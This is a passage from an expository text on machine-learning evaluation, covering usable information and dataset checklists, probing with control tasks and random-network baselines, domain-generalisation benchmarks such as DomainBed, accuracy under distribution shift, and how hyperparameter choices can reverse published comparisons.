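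Most neural classifiers can meet this condition. A more common problem, which shift detectors also have, is that training may not find the best predictor in the class. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) points out that this applies to large language models too.

Finite data make this worse. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from *N* items differs from the true usable information by at most

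4R + 2B√(2 log(1/δ) / *N*).

R measures how well the class can fit random noise, and B limits how extreme the logarithms of the predicted probabilities can be. With 10,000 items, B = 5 and 95% confidence, the margin would be 0.39 bits even if R were zero. Like the earlier bound based on VC dimension, this one describes the worst case and is wider for richer classes, which have a larger R.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the tenth pass, the estimated usable information had fallen to its lowest point for every model, although accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models had over-fitted and become less sure of the correct labels long before they began to choose wrong ones. An analyst who trained the models for longer would have reported a weaker signal in the same data.

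Lee and Kondor found a case in which a larger class of models did worse than a smaller class it contains. They trained models to judge whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 scores computed from a language model's internal states. With the largest of three language models, a full quadratic model had an AUC of 0.872, while a version restricted to one product of two linear functions plus a linear term reached 0.955. The full quadratic model was flexible enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995, but it generalised less well.

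### Ten tests for a dataset

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns usable information into pass-or-fail tests of datasets. Each of the five quantities it measures gives two opposite tests, depending on whether the analyst wants the value above or below 0.01 bits.

| Usable information about the label | Passes if above 0.01 | Passes if below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole input | Viability | Unviability |
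| In one feature alone | Applicability | Inapplicability |
| In everything except the feature | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity |
| In the whole input, beyond what the feature provides | Insufficiency | Sufficiency |
| In the whole input, beyond what everything except the feature provides | Necessity | Redundancy |

The last two rows use a conditional version of usable information from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). The analyst trains one model on the known part of the input and another on the whole input. The extra information is the difference in their uncertainty.

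In the checklist's hate speech example, swear words should pass an applicability test because they should help to identify hate speech. They should also pass an insufficiency test because they should not be enough on their own. On a well-known collection of tweets, the full text had 0.649 bits of usable information and the offensive words alone had 0.563. Zhang and colleagues report that the insufficiency test passes at a threshold of 0.01 bits but fails at 0.1.

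Within a checklist, the data and features vary but the model stays the same. The results below all come from T5-base, a fairly small language model.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Both sentences | 0.969 |
| SNLI | Only the words that the sentences share | 0.289 |
| SHP | Both responses | 0.117 |
| SHP | Only the difference in length | 0.066 |
| SHP | Only the complexity of the words | 0.006 |
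| UltraFeedback | Both responses | 0.0247 |
| UltraFeedback | Only the non-English text | 0.0003 |

SHP and UltraFeedback record which of two responses to a prompt is better, as judged by Reddit users' votes on comments in SHP and by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

In SNLI, the words two sentences share should not reveal whether one implies the other, yet they contain almost 30% of the usable information, so the inapplicability test fails. The test would pass with a different model only if that model could use almost none of those 0.289 bits.

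Word complexity is much closer to the threshold. When two answers are equally likely, a model that is equally confident in every answer provides 0.01 bits if it is right about 56% of the time, and the measured 0.006 bits if it is right about 54.6% of the time. A signal test could detect the latter advantage over chance with roughly 740 held-out pairs, and SHP has 385,000 pairs in all. The failed applicability test therefore means that T5-base found too little information to matter by the chosen standard. It is not evidence that word complexity and preference are unrelated.

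Word complexity is only 0.004 bits below the threshold, so using another model could easily raise it above. On the hate-speech tweets, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured 0.724 bits with the language model BERT, while Zhang and colleagues measured 0.649 bits with another, DistilGPT2. The gap of 0.075 bits may partly reflect other differences between the two studies, but it is more than seven times the threshold.

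The score also depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues computed the word-complexity score separately for several Reddit communities. It was 0.029 and 0.017 bits in two communities on specialised subjects, science and cars, and as low as −0.086 in another. The negative figure may be noise, or the model may have learned a pattern that worsens its predictions in that community. Either way, the score varies between communities by far more than 0.01.

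UltraFeedback as a whole passes the viability test by only 0.015 bits, so it might fail with a weaker or over-fitted model. Its non-English text scores 0.0003, far below the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that UltraFeedback is in effect an English dataset. But T5 learned mostly from English, so it is poorly suited to testing whether text in other languages is informative. A multilingual model would provide a better check, and planting a signal in the non-English text would show whether T5-base could have found one at all.

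### Do a small model's scores carry over?

Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that a small model's scores can help select training data for a much larger one. They used T5-base to score pairs of responses, removed the pairs with negative scores, and trained Mistral-7B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, on the rest. They then measured preference accuracy, which is how often the trained model gives the better response a higher probability. On HH-harmless, a set of human preferences about harmful requests, filtering removed about a fifth of the pairs and raised accuracy from 60.42% to 64.63%. Removing the same number at random gave 60.72%, so the gain came from which pairs they removed.

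On UltraFeedback, filtering removed almost half of the pairs, but preference accuracy rose only from 55.05% to 55.50%. A second measure, how often training raised the probability of the better response by more than that of the worse one, fell from 72.35% to 71.00%. So filtering reduced the data needed for training but did not clearly improve the model.

These results support a narrower claim than the checklist needs. Zhang and colleagues read the eight lowest-scoring pairs in HH-harmless and judged three to be mislabelled and three ambiguous. Wrong labels are bad for any model, so it makes sense that a small model can help a large one by finding them. But if a small model finds no information in a feature, a larger model may still be able to use it.

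Individual scores also agree better between models on some datasets than on others. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between different models' pointwise scores on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. They attribute the lower correlations to CoLA having less usable information, which makes the scores noisier. If so, scores are least likely to carry over between models when a signal is weak, which is also when a verdict is likely to be near the threshold.

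### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful model creates the opposite danger when researchers study what a neural network represents internally. They often train a probe, a classifier that reads the network's internal states and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe is powerful, its success may not show that the network represents parts of speech, because the probe might only need to recognise each word and could then learn the parts of speech itself.

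Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. The language network could not have learned these tags in training, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo, a language network from 2018.

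| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorising random tags. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it made no useful difference here. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units worked much better.

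Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

### Simple probes or powerful ones?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. Let *T* be the part of speech, *R* the network's representation of the word and *q* the probe. Then

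I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*),

where the left side is Shannon's mutual information and H_q is the probe's average loss. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. In their view, there is no difference between learning the task and finding that the representation encodes it.

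The inequality is correct, but Pimentel and colleagues prove that Shannon's measure has an awkward consequence here. A network cannot add information to a sentence, and if it gives every sentence a different representation, it doesn't lose any either. Its representations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentences. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept all sentences distinct, as it is of an encrypted review. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on the purpose of probing and call for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

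A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as connecting the two sides, helps to locate the disagreement:

probe's loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + the probe's approximation error.

A high loss may mean that the representation lacks the information or that the probe failed to extract it. Researchers who favour powerful probes want to minimise the loss from failed extraction so that they can estimate how much information is present. Those who favour simple probes want to know how much a limited probe can extract, so they treat that loss as part of the answer. Usable information covers both aims, provided that the researcher states which class of probe the result refers to.

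Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take a third approach, measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. They report that, unlike selectivity, it does not require careful tuning, even with a powerful probe.

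Control tasks have also given misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and reports 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below the probe's accuracy on parts of speech. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Control tasks use random tags, on the assumption that only the probe can then supply the answers. But the probe still needs to recognise each word, and it gets the word's identity from the representation. A high control score may therefore be partly a sign of a good representation.

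### Comparisons with untrained networks

Recent work often replaces random labels with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes that researchers also run every probe on copies of the network with randomised weights. With *B* copies, the p-value is (1 + the number of copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the original network) / (*B* + 1).

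Comparing the trained BERT with 100 random copies changed the conclusions considerably. Linear probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than chance on every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random copies on any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only on the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the internal states of Pythia, a language model, to test whether it represents where those places are. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained network's initial word representations, which already contained a good deal of geographical information, but the trained network's final layers still did clearly better than those of the copies.

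A failure on this test may depend on the probe used. The sentiment probes were linear, used 1,000 sentences and averaged over all the words in each one. A different probe might find something that training added.

Controls can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The paper therefore trained one set of control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other.

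The choice of probe does not always change the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and how accuracy changed from layer to layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), however, describes work in which nonlinear probes recovered grammatical structure better than comparable linear ones in several languages, and warns against treating a linear probe's failure as proof that the information is absent.

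If linear probes are too weak and unrestricted ones too strong, researchers need a principled way to choose something in between. Lee and Kondor propose one based on the fact that two networks can produce identical outputs while using different coordinates for their final internal states. They argue that a class of probes should therefore not depend on those coordinates, and prove that any such class, if also suitably limited in size, must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree one gives linear probes, and degree two adds quadratic ones. The proof covers only a network's final layer and doesn't determine which degree to use.

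The same problem affects attempts to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm by mapping its internal states onto the algorithm's steps and then intervening on them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. With no limit on the map's complexity, a successful match is therefore no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

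### Which reader to choose

An analyst who wants to show that data lack some information should normally include the most capable model available in the tests. Suppose the eye clinic wanted to publish its retinal photographs and needed to know whether they revealed the patients' sex. A linear classifier's failure to predict sex would be little reassurance, because anyone could later try a deep network.

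The most capable model can still be the wrong choice. With little data it may over-fit, as the full quadratic models did, and it may succeed by finding real but trivial differences. Its results also don't show what a different reader, such as a person, could learn from the same data. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million Etsy product listings and measured how much the text revealed about whether an AI agent would select the product. This rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, and the rise held up when they measured it with a different family of models. In a separate study with people, they found little or no change in the information that humans could use. The language-model result would therefore have misled a seller who wanted to know whether the new wording helped human shoppers.

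A large network might extract signs of cancer from a new type of scan that the hospital's current classifier cannot use. The engineers could correctly report that the scans contain the signal, but they would have to replace the classifier before any patient benefited.

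## Conclusions about robustness that changed with tuning or model choice

General claims about how models behave under distribution shift are also based on tests of particular models with particular settings. When researchers repeated the comparisons as sweeps, running them over a stated range of architectures and hyper-parameters, several well-known claims changed and others held up.

### DomainBed

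Suppose the hospital has labelled scans from three machines and wants a classifier that also works on a fourth, from which it has no data. Researchers call this domain generalisation, and each machine is a domain. The simplest approach is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, which pools all the scans and minimises the average error on them. During the 2010s, researchers published dozens of alternatives, many of which add a penalty that pushes the network to treat the domains alike. Most papers reported an improvement, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures.

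Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing these methods under the same conditions. It included 14 algorithms, one of them ordinary training, and seven image datasets. One dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another has wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyper-parameters, trained a network with each, and chose one network by a fixed rule. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 networks in total.

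Choosing a network is normally easy, because engineers can try the candidates on held-out data from the distribution they care about. Here there are no such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the network that is most accurate on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each combination of hyper-parameters several times, leaving out a different training domain each time, and picks the combination with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains.
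- The oracle rule picks the network that is most accurate on images from the test domain. Nobody could use it in practice, but it gives an idea of how much better selection might help.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | Best alternative | Worst alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6% | 67.5% (CORAL) | 63.3% (MMD) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2% | 65.0% (CORAL) | 60.6% (VREx) |
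| Oracle | 68.7% | 69.2% (CORAL) | 66.9% (IRM and MMD) |

(Average accuracy on unseen domains over the seven datasets.)

No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training at the 5% level. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also state that none was ahead by more than one point, but their results show CORAL ahead by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's internal features. With three repetitions, a significance test has little power, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that CORAL has no advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend it alongside ordinary training.

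They also compared tuned ordinary training with the best published result on each of four datasets. Ordinary training averaged 81.9%, against 81.6% for the published results, partly because some earlier papers had used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Switching from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 improved ordinary training by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead under training-domain validation. A paper that compared a new algorithm on a large network with older results from small ones could easily have attributed the gain from the larger network to the algorithm.

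### Why a method needs a rule for choosing its settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing hyper-parameters. For example, setting a penalty's strength to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it very high may make the network discard most of what it needs for the task. The best value in between depends on how the new domain relates to the old ones, which cannot be learned from the training data. Training-domain validation assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that old and new domains are all random draws from one population. Two teams could run the same algorithm under these two assumptions and deploy very different classifiers, so a published accuracy depends on both the algorithm and the rule. If a paper does not state its rule, its authors may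 even have tuned on the test domain.

The choice of selection rule can decide whether a method appears to work. In the Colored MNIST dataset, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. IRM, a method that looks for features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain, scored 67.7% under the oracle rule, against 57.8% for ordinary training. Under training-domain validation, IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. Colour helps on the training domains, so this rule selects networks that rely on it over networks that would have done better on the new domain.

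Poor results should be interpreted with the same care. Setting the penalty to zero makes most of the algorithms behave like ordinary training, so with a wide enough search and a perfect selection rule they would do about as well as ordinary training or better. MMD, which penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between domains, scores 3.3 points lower than ordinary training. This means that the search or the selection rule failed, and the idea behind the method may still be sound.

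MMD's results also changed between two versions of the study. In the 2020 preprint, which covered nine algorithms and 45,900 networks, MMD came first under leave-one-domain-out validation with an average accuracy of 64.7%. In the final version it came thirteenth out of 14 with 60.7%. More than half of the drop came from one dataset, DomainNet, where its accuracy fell from 39.3% to 23.4%. The 23.4% figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, so the three repetitions must have given very different results.

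In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) points out that information about the test domain can leak into DomainBed's results even when researchers follow its rules. Researchers choose the range of hyper-parameters to search, and they may base that choice on values they already know work on the test data. Yu also objects that DomainBed allows different hyper-parameters for each test domain, even though the aim is a model that works on many unseen domains.

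### A reply with simpler models

In DomainBed, training-domain validation generally worked better than leave-one-domain-out. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reached the opposite conclusion by controlling model complexity directly.

They begin with a bound. Suppose there are *n* training domains with *m* images each, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected loss on new domains is at most

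training loss + 2R_*mn* + 2R_*n* + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2*mn*)) + 3√(log(2/δ) / (2*n*)).

As in the bound on usable information, the R terms measure how well the model class can fit random noise, here in a sample of *mn* or *n* items. Collecting more images from the same domains does not shrink the terms that depend only on *n*. A flexible model can over-fit to a few domains, just as it can to a few images, so the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for the old ones.

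The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With three domains and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 2.6, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 2,000 domains. But the prediction about simpler models is easy to test.

Li and colleagues tested linear classifiers, mostly on fixed features from a pretrained image network. One hyper-parameter controls the complexity of such a classifier, and training is fast, so they could try nearly all the relevant values, from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰. On all six datasets, the best classifier for a new domain was simpler than the best one for the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation also chose simpler models than training-domain validation. The models it chose were more accurate in eight of 11 comparisons, by up to 6.6 points, and less accurate in the other three, by at most 0.2 points.

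Li and colleagues call this result decisive and attribute DomainBed's different finding to its limited search, since 20 random settings and three repetitions are very few for a deep network with many hyper-parameters. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. For ordinary training, about 60% of the gap between the two rules in DomainBed comes from Colored MNIST, which Li and colleagues did not use. On the wildlife pictures, which both studies used, the results conflict. Leave-one-domain-out validation was 4.7 points worse in DomainBed, or about two standard errors, but 6.6 points better with Li and colleagues' linear classifiers on the larger of two pretrained networks. The case for leave-one-domain-out validation is therefore strong for linear models but less certain for networks trained in full.

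Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks with eight of the DomainBed algorithms, then measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights. They next trained an untuned network in the ordinary way and saved a snapshot every 300 steps. The snapshots varied in accuracy about as much as the networks from the different algorithms did over a similar range of complexity. The length of training can therefore affect accuracy as much as the choice of algorithm.

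The reply did not change DomainBed's main conclusion, since Li and colleagues also favour ordinary training, with suitable regularisation. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that, on most problems, ordinary training is more accurate on new domains, but the specialised methods lose less accuracy between old domains and new. The paper suggests that these methods' penalties interfere with learning the task, which lowers accuracy on all domains. Someone who measured robustness by the size of the drop would recommend the specialised methods, while a hospital that cares about the number of correct diagnoses would normally prefer ordinary training.

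### Accuracy on the line

Earlier sections left open how much the harm from a shift usually varies between models. One answer is that the harm is highly predictable. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and modern image networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data (ordinary accuracy) against its accuracy after a shift (shifted accuracy).

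On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, the replacement test set described earlier, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Changing the hyper-parameters, training length or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not away from it.

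The line is straight only after each accuracy has gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a line could arise. Suppose that inputs with label *y*, which is +1 or −1, are normally distributed around *y*μ, with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions. A shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves μ by a distance β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1, the ordinary accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), and

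Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) θ·Δ.

Only the last term can move classifiers off a common line. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√*d*. If the slope α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% will have accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95% after the shift, so they all get worse but stay in the same order.

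This may not be universal, so a hospital can't assume that it could estimate how a shift would affect next year's classifier from its ordinary accuracy alone. The two heart-disease models described earlier had similar AUCs before the shift and very different ones after it. The theoretical argument also fails if the shift affects a feature that some classifiers use more than others.

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions themselves. On the Camelyon17 tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test data had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on shifted data. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theory predicts. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained networks followed a different line from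 networks trained from scratch.

A larger study found that the line was not even the typical case. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took nine pretrained architectures and fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. They measured ordinary and shifted accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets and saw four patterns:

- a rising line, for example between clip art and sketches
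- a vertical line, where networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy have very different shifted accuracies
- a horizontal line near zero, where no network copes with the shift
- a cloud with no clear trend

They never saw a trend in which higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. They concluded that maximising ordinary accuracy is still a good strategy for achieving high accuracy on shifted data.

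### How a sweep can be wide and still biased

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find falling lines on Camelyon17, one of the datasets Wenzel and colleagues had used. They started with ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same starting network, those trained for longer tended to have higher ordinary accuracy and lower shifted accuracy.

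The trend was faint because these classifiers differed little in ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues therefore trained 24,000 more, adding a term to the loss that rewards classifiers for relying on different features. These covered a much wider range of accuracy, and the downward trend was obvious for several of the starting networks, often after an initial rise.

They then reproduced the earlier result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers that had trained for ten passes and plotting all ten starting networks together. The falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

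For example, suppose that during each training run, accuracy on the old hospital's slides rises from 90% to 96%, while accuracy on a new hospital's slides falls from 80% to 70% in one run and from 70% to 60% in another. The relation is inverse within both runs, but a researcher who keeps only the finished networks sees one at 96% and 70% and another at 96% and 60%, and concludes that the two accuracies are unrelated. Widening the sweep by a thousand runs would not reveal the decline, because every network in it would have finished training.

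Wenzel and colleagues tested a very large number of datasets and nine architectures, but a narrower range of training settings. They first tried many learning rates and training lengths on part of the data, then kept four combinations that included the best networks for each architecture. This saves a lot of computing, but it tends to leave out networks with mediocre ordinary accuracy, which are needed to tell whether a trade-off exists. Teney and colleagues add that different architectures often learn to rely on similar features, so trying many architectures does not ensure a variety of features.

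They give a more extreme example from 2023, in which researchers introducing a new benchmark tuned every method for ordinary accuracy. All the methods scored 98% to 99%, and the researchers reported no correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. Because ordinary accuracy barely varied, the researchers had little chance of finding a correlation.

DomainBed's training-domain validation has the same bias, because it discards any network that gives up ordinary accuracy for robustness. This bias does not seem to explain why no method clearly beat ordinary training, since the best method was still only half a point ahead on average under the oracle rule, which selects networks by their accuracy on the new domain. However, the oracle rule compared only fully trained networks, so it would have missed any that were more robust earlier in training.

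Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found inverse relations in four. The tasks included assigning scientific abstracts from a different period to subject categories and classifying birds when the usual link between bird and background no longer held. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. Their datasets can't provide that estimate, because they were looking for inverse relations and chose datasets that researchers already use to study shifts.

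A trade-off between ordinary and shifted accuracy is also specific to a class of models and how they are trained, and need not be a property of the data. On Camelyon17, methods that use additional knowledge about the task have exceeded both the best ordinary accuracy and the best shifted accuracy from Teney and colleagues' experiments.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described models as underspecified when the training data and objective do not determine which of several equally accurate solutions training will find. These solutions may rely on different features and so behave differently after a shift. A choice as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one training finds.

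A vertical line could also appear because the ordinary test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues argued that, in that case, the same architectures should do best after every shift, but the order looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

Underspecification can also change the results of comparisons between methods that rely on a trained network. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, studied sample-level detection methods, which flag individual unfamiliar inputs using a score computed from a classifier's outputs or internal features. Papers rank these methods by AUC, and the winner's lead is often small, ranging from 0.1 to 2.5 points in eight standard comparisons that Szyc and colleagues list.

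They changed details that many papers leave out. Three publicly available versions of the ResNet architecture for CIFAR-10, all with about 100 layers, gave these results when the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers:

| ResNet version | Classification accuracy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | Largest output | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 92.5 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
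| B | 93.6% | 93.6 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 91.4 |
| C | 92.9% | 88.9 | 89.7 | 70.1 | 90.0 |

(The last four columns give the AUC, multiplied by 100, of four of the seven detection methods.)

The local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, is the worst of these four methods with version A and the best with version C. If a paper reported only "ResNet", readers could not predict which result to expect.

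The seed had an even larger effect. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet with ten seeds, and its classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points. The AUC of the nearest-neighbour method had a standard deviation of 14.9 points, with 50 points between the best seed and the worst, so the method could rank first or last depending on the seed. The average over ten seeds still has a standard error of 4.7 points, nearly twice the largest lead in the eight published comparisons.

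Szyc and colleagues suggest that this happens because classification and detection depend on different properties of a network. To classify well, a network only has to place images on the correct side of its decision boundaries. Detection methods based on distances also depend on how the network arranges images within each class, which training for accuracy does little to constrain. Methods based on internal features varied more between seeds than methods based on the network's outputs, which is consistent with this explanation.

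The split between training and test data also affected which method came first. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, any of four methods could rank first. But taking a different random sample of the unfamiliar images had almost no effect on the scores or rankings. When the familiar and unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are similar collections, the rankings also stayed the same during the last part of training.

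Research on texture bias had a similar problem. Image networks tend to recognise objects by local texture more than by overall shape, which can make them fail on sketches or silhouettes. Several groups proposed methods to correct this, usually by training on objects with misleading textures. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2023) found that many evaluations of these methods reported a single run and did not specify which stage of training they had used.

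Kalischek and colleagues trained ten networks with each of several methods and tested them after every pass through the training data. Accuracy on the altered images varied so much, both between and within runs, that changing the rule for picking the final network could reverse the ranking of two methods. BiasBed therefore offers three rules. The first takes the best test score from any stage of training, which they include only to show how misleading it is. The second averages the scores from the last few stages, and the third picks the stage with the highest ordinary accuracy.

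BiasBed also criticises DomainBed for averaging accuracies over datasets of very different difficulty. It instead ranks the methods within each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. On the texture datasets, no existing method was significantly better than ordinary training, so the large fluctuations could explain the improvements in the experiments.

### Findings that held up

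Ordinary training did well in DomainBed, in Li and colleagues' experiments and in BiasBed, although these studies used different models, datasets and selection rules. None of them proves that a better method is impossible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a broad negative claim cannot be proved, because it does not specify an exact experimental setting. But anyone who proposes a new method now has to compare it with ordinary training that has been tuned just as carefully.

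Accuracy on ordinary data also remains a useful guide, on average, to accuracy on shifted data. When Wenzel and colleagues averaged over all their datasets, the nine architectures ranked in almost the same order before and after the shift. The best, a transformer called Deit, had an error rate of 10.1% on ordinary data and 36.4% on shifted data. The worst, DenseNet, had error rates of 14.5% and 44.3%. The order did change in some individual cases, so these averages are more useful for choosing an architecture for many future tasks than for predicting the effect of one particular shift.

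In Wenzel and colleagues' study, accuracy on other shifted datasets was the most reliable predictor, ahead of ordinary accuracy. This evidence from deep networks supports Li and colleagues' preference for leave-one-domain-out validation, which was based on linear models. For the hospital, labelled scans from a machine not used in training are therefore especially valuable. The engineers could use them to compare candidate classifiers, including some from early in training that do slightly worse on the old machines.

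## How to choose what to vary and how to read the result

Some of the sweeps described so far covered thousands of networks but were still misleading, because the researchers had kept only fully trained or well-tuned ones. Engineers who use a sweep to recheck a result have to choose settings such as which hyper-parameters to vary, over what range and in how many steps, and these choices can determine what they find.

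### Two grids, two winners

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, call these settings "hyper-hyperparameters" and show that they can reverse a comparison. In one experiment, they trained a recurrent network on text from Wikipedia with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Heavy-ball momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new step. Nesterov momentum does this too, but calculates the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to take the weights. They chose the learning rate by grid search, which means trying every value on a list and keeping the best. The winner depended on the list:

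- With 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, Nesterov momentum did better.
- With 10, 20, 30 and 40, heavy-ball momentum did better.

The shorter list only removes values from the longer one, so, apart from random variation between runs, it can't improve an optimiser's best result. Nesterov momentum's best result must therefore have worsened more than heavy-ball momentum's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nesterov's lowest error score is 100 at a learning rate of 15 and 104 at a rate of 10, while heavy-ball's lowest is 102 at a rate of 10. Removing 15 from the list turns Nesterov's two-point lead into a two-point deficit.

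Another of their examples overturns a well-known finding. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that heavy-ball momentum and plain gradient descent gave more accurate image classifiers than Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam's step is

η*m* / (√*v* + ε),

where η is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. Wilson and colleagues left ε at its default of 10⁻⁸. Cooper and colleagues got the same result with that value, but when they tuned ε as well, all three optimisers were about equally accurate. They had expected this. When ε is much larger than √*v*, the step is close to (η/ε)*m*, which is heavy-ball momentum with a learning rate of η/ε.

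A significance test would not have exposed the problem, because repeating the runs gives a more precise estimate for the chosen range but can't show what would have happened outside that range.

### Defended random search

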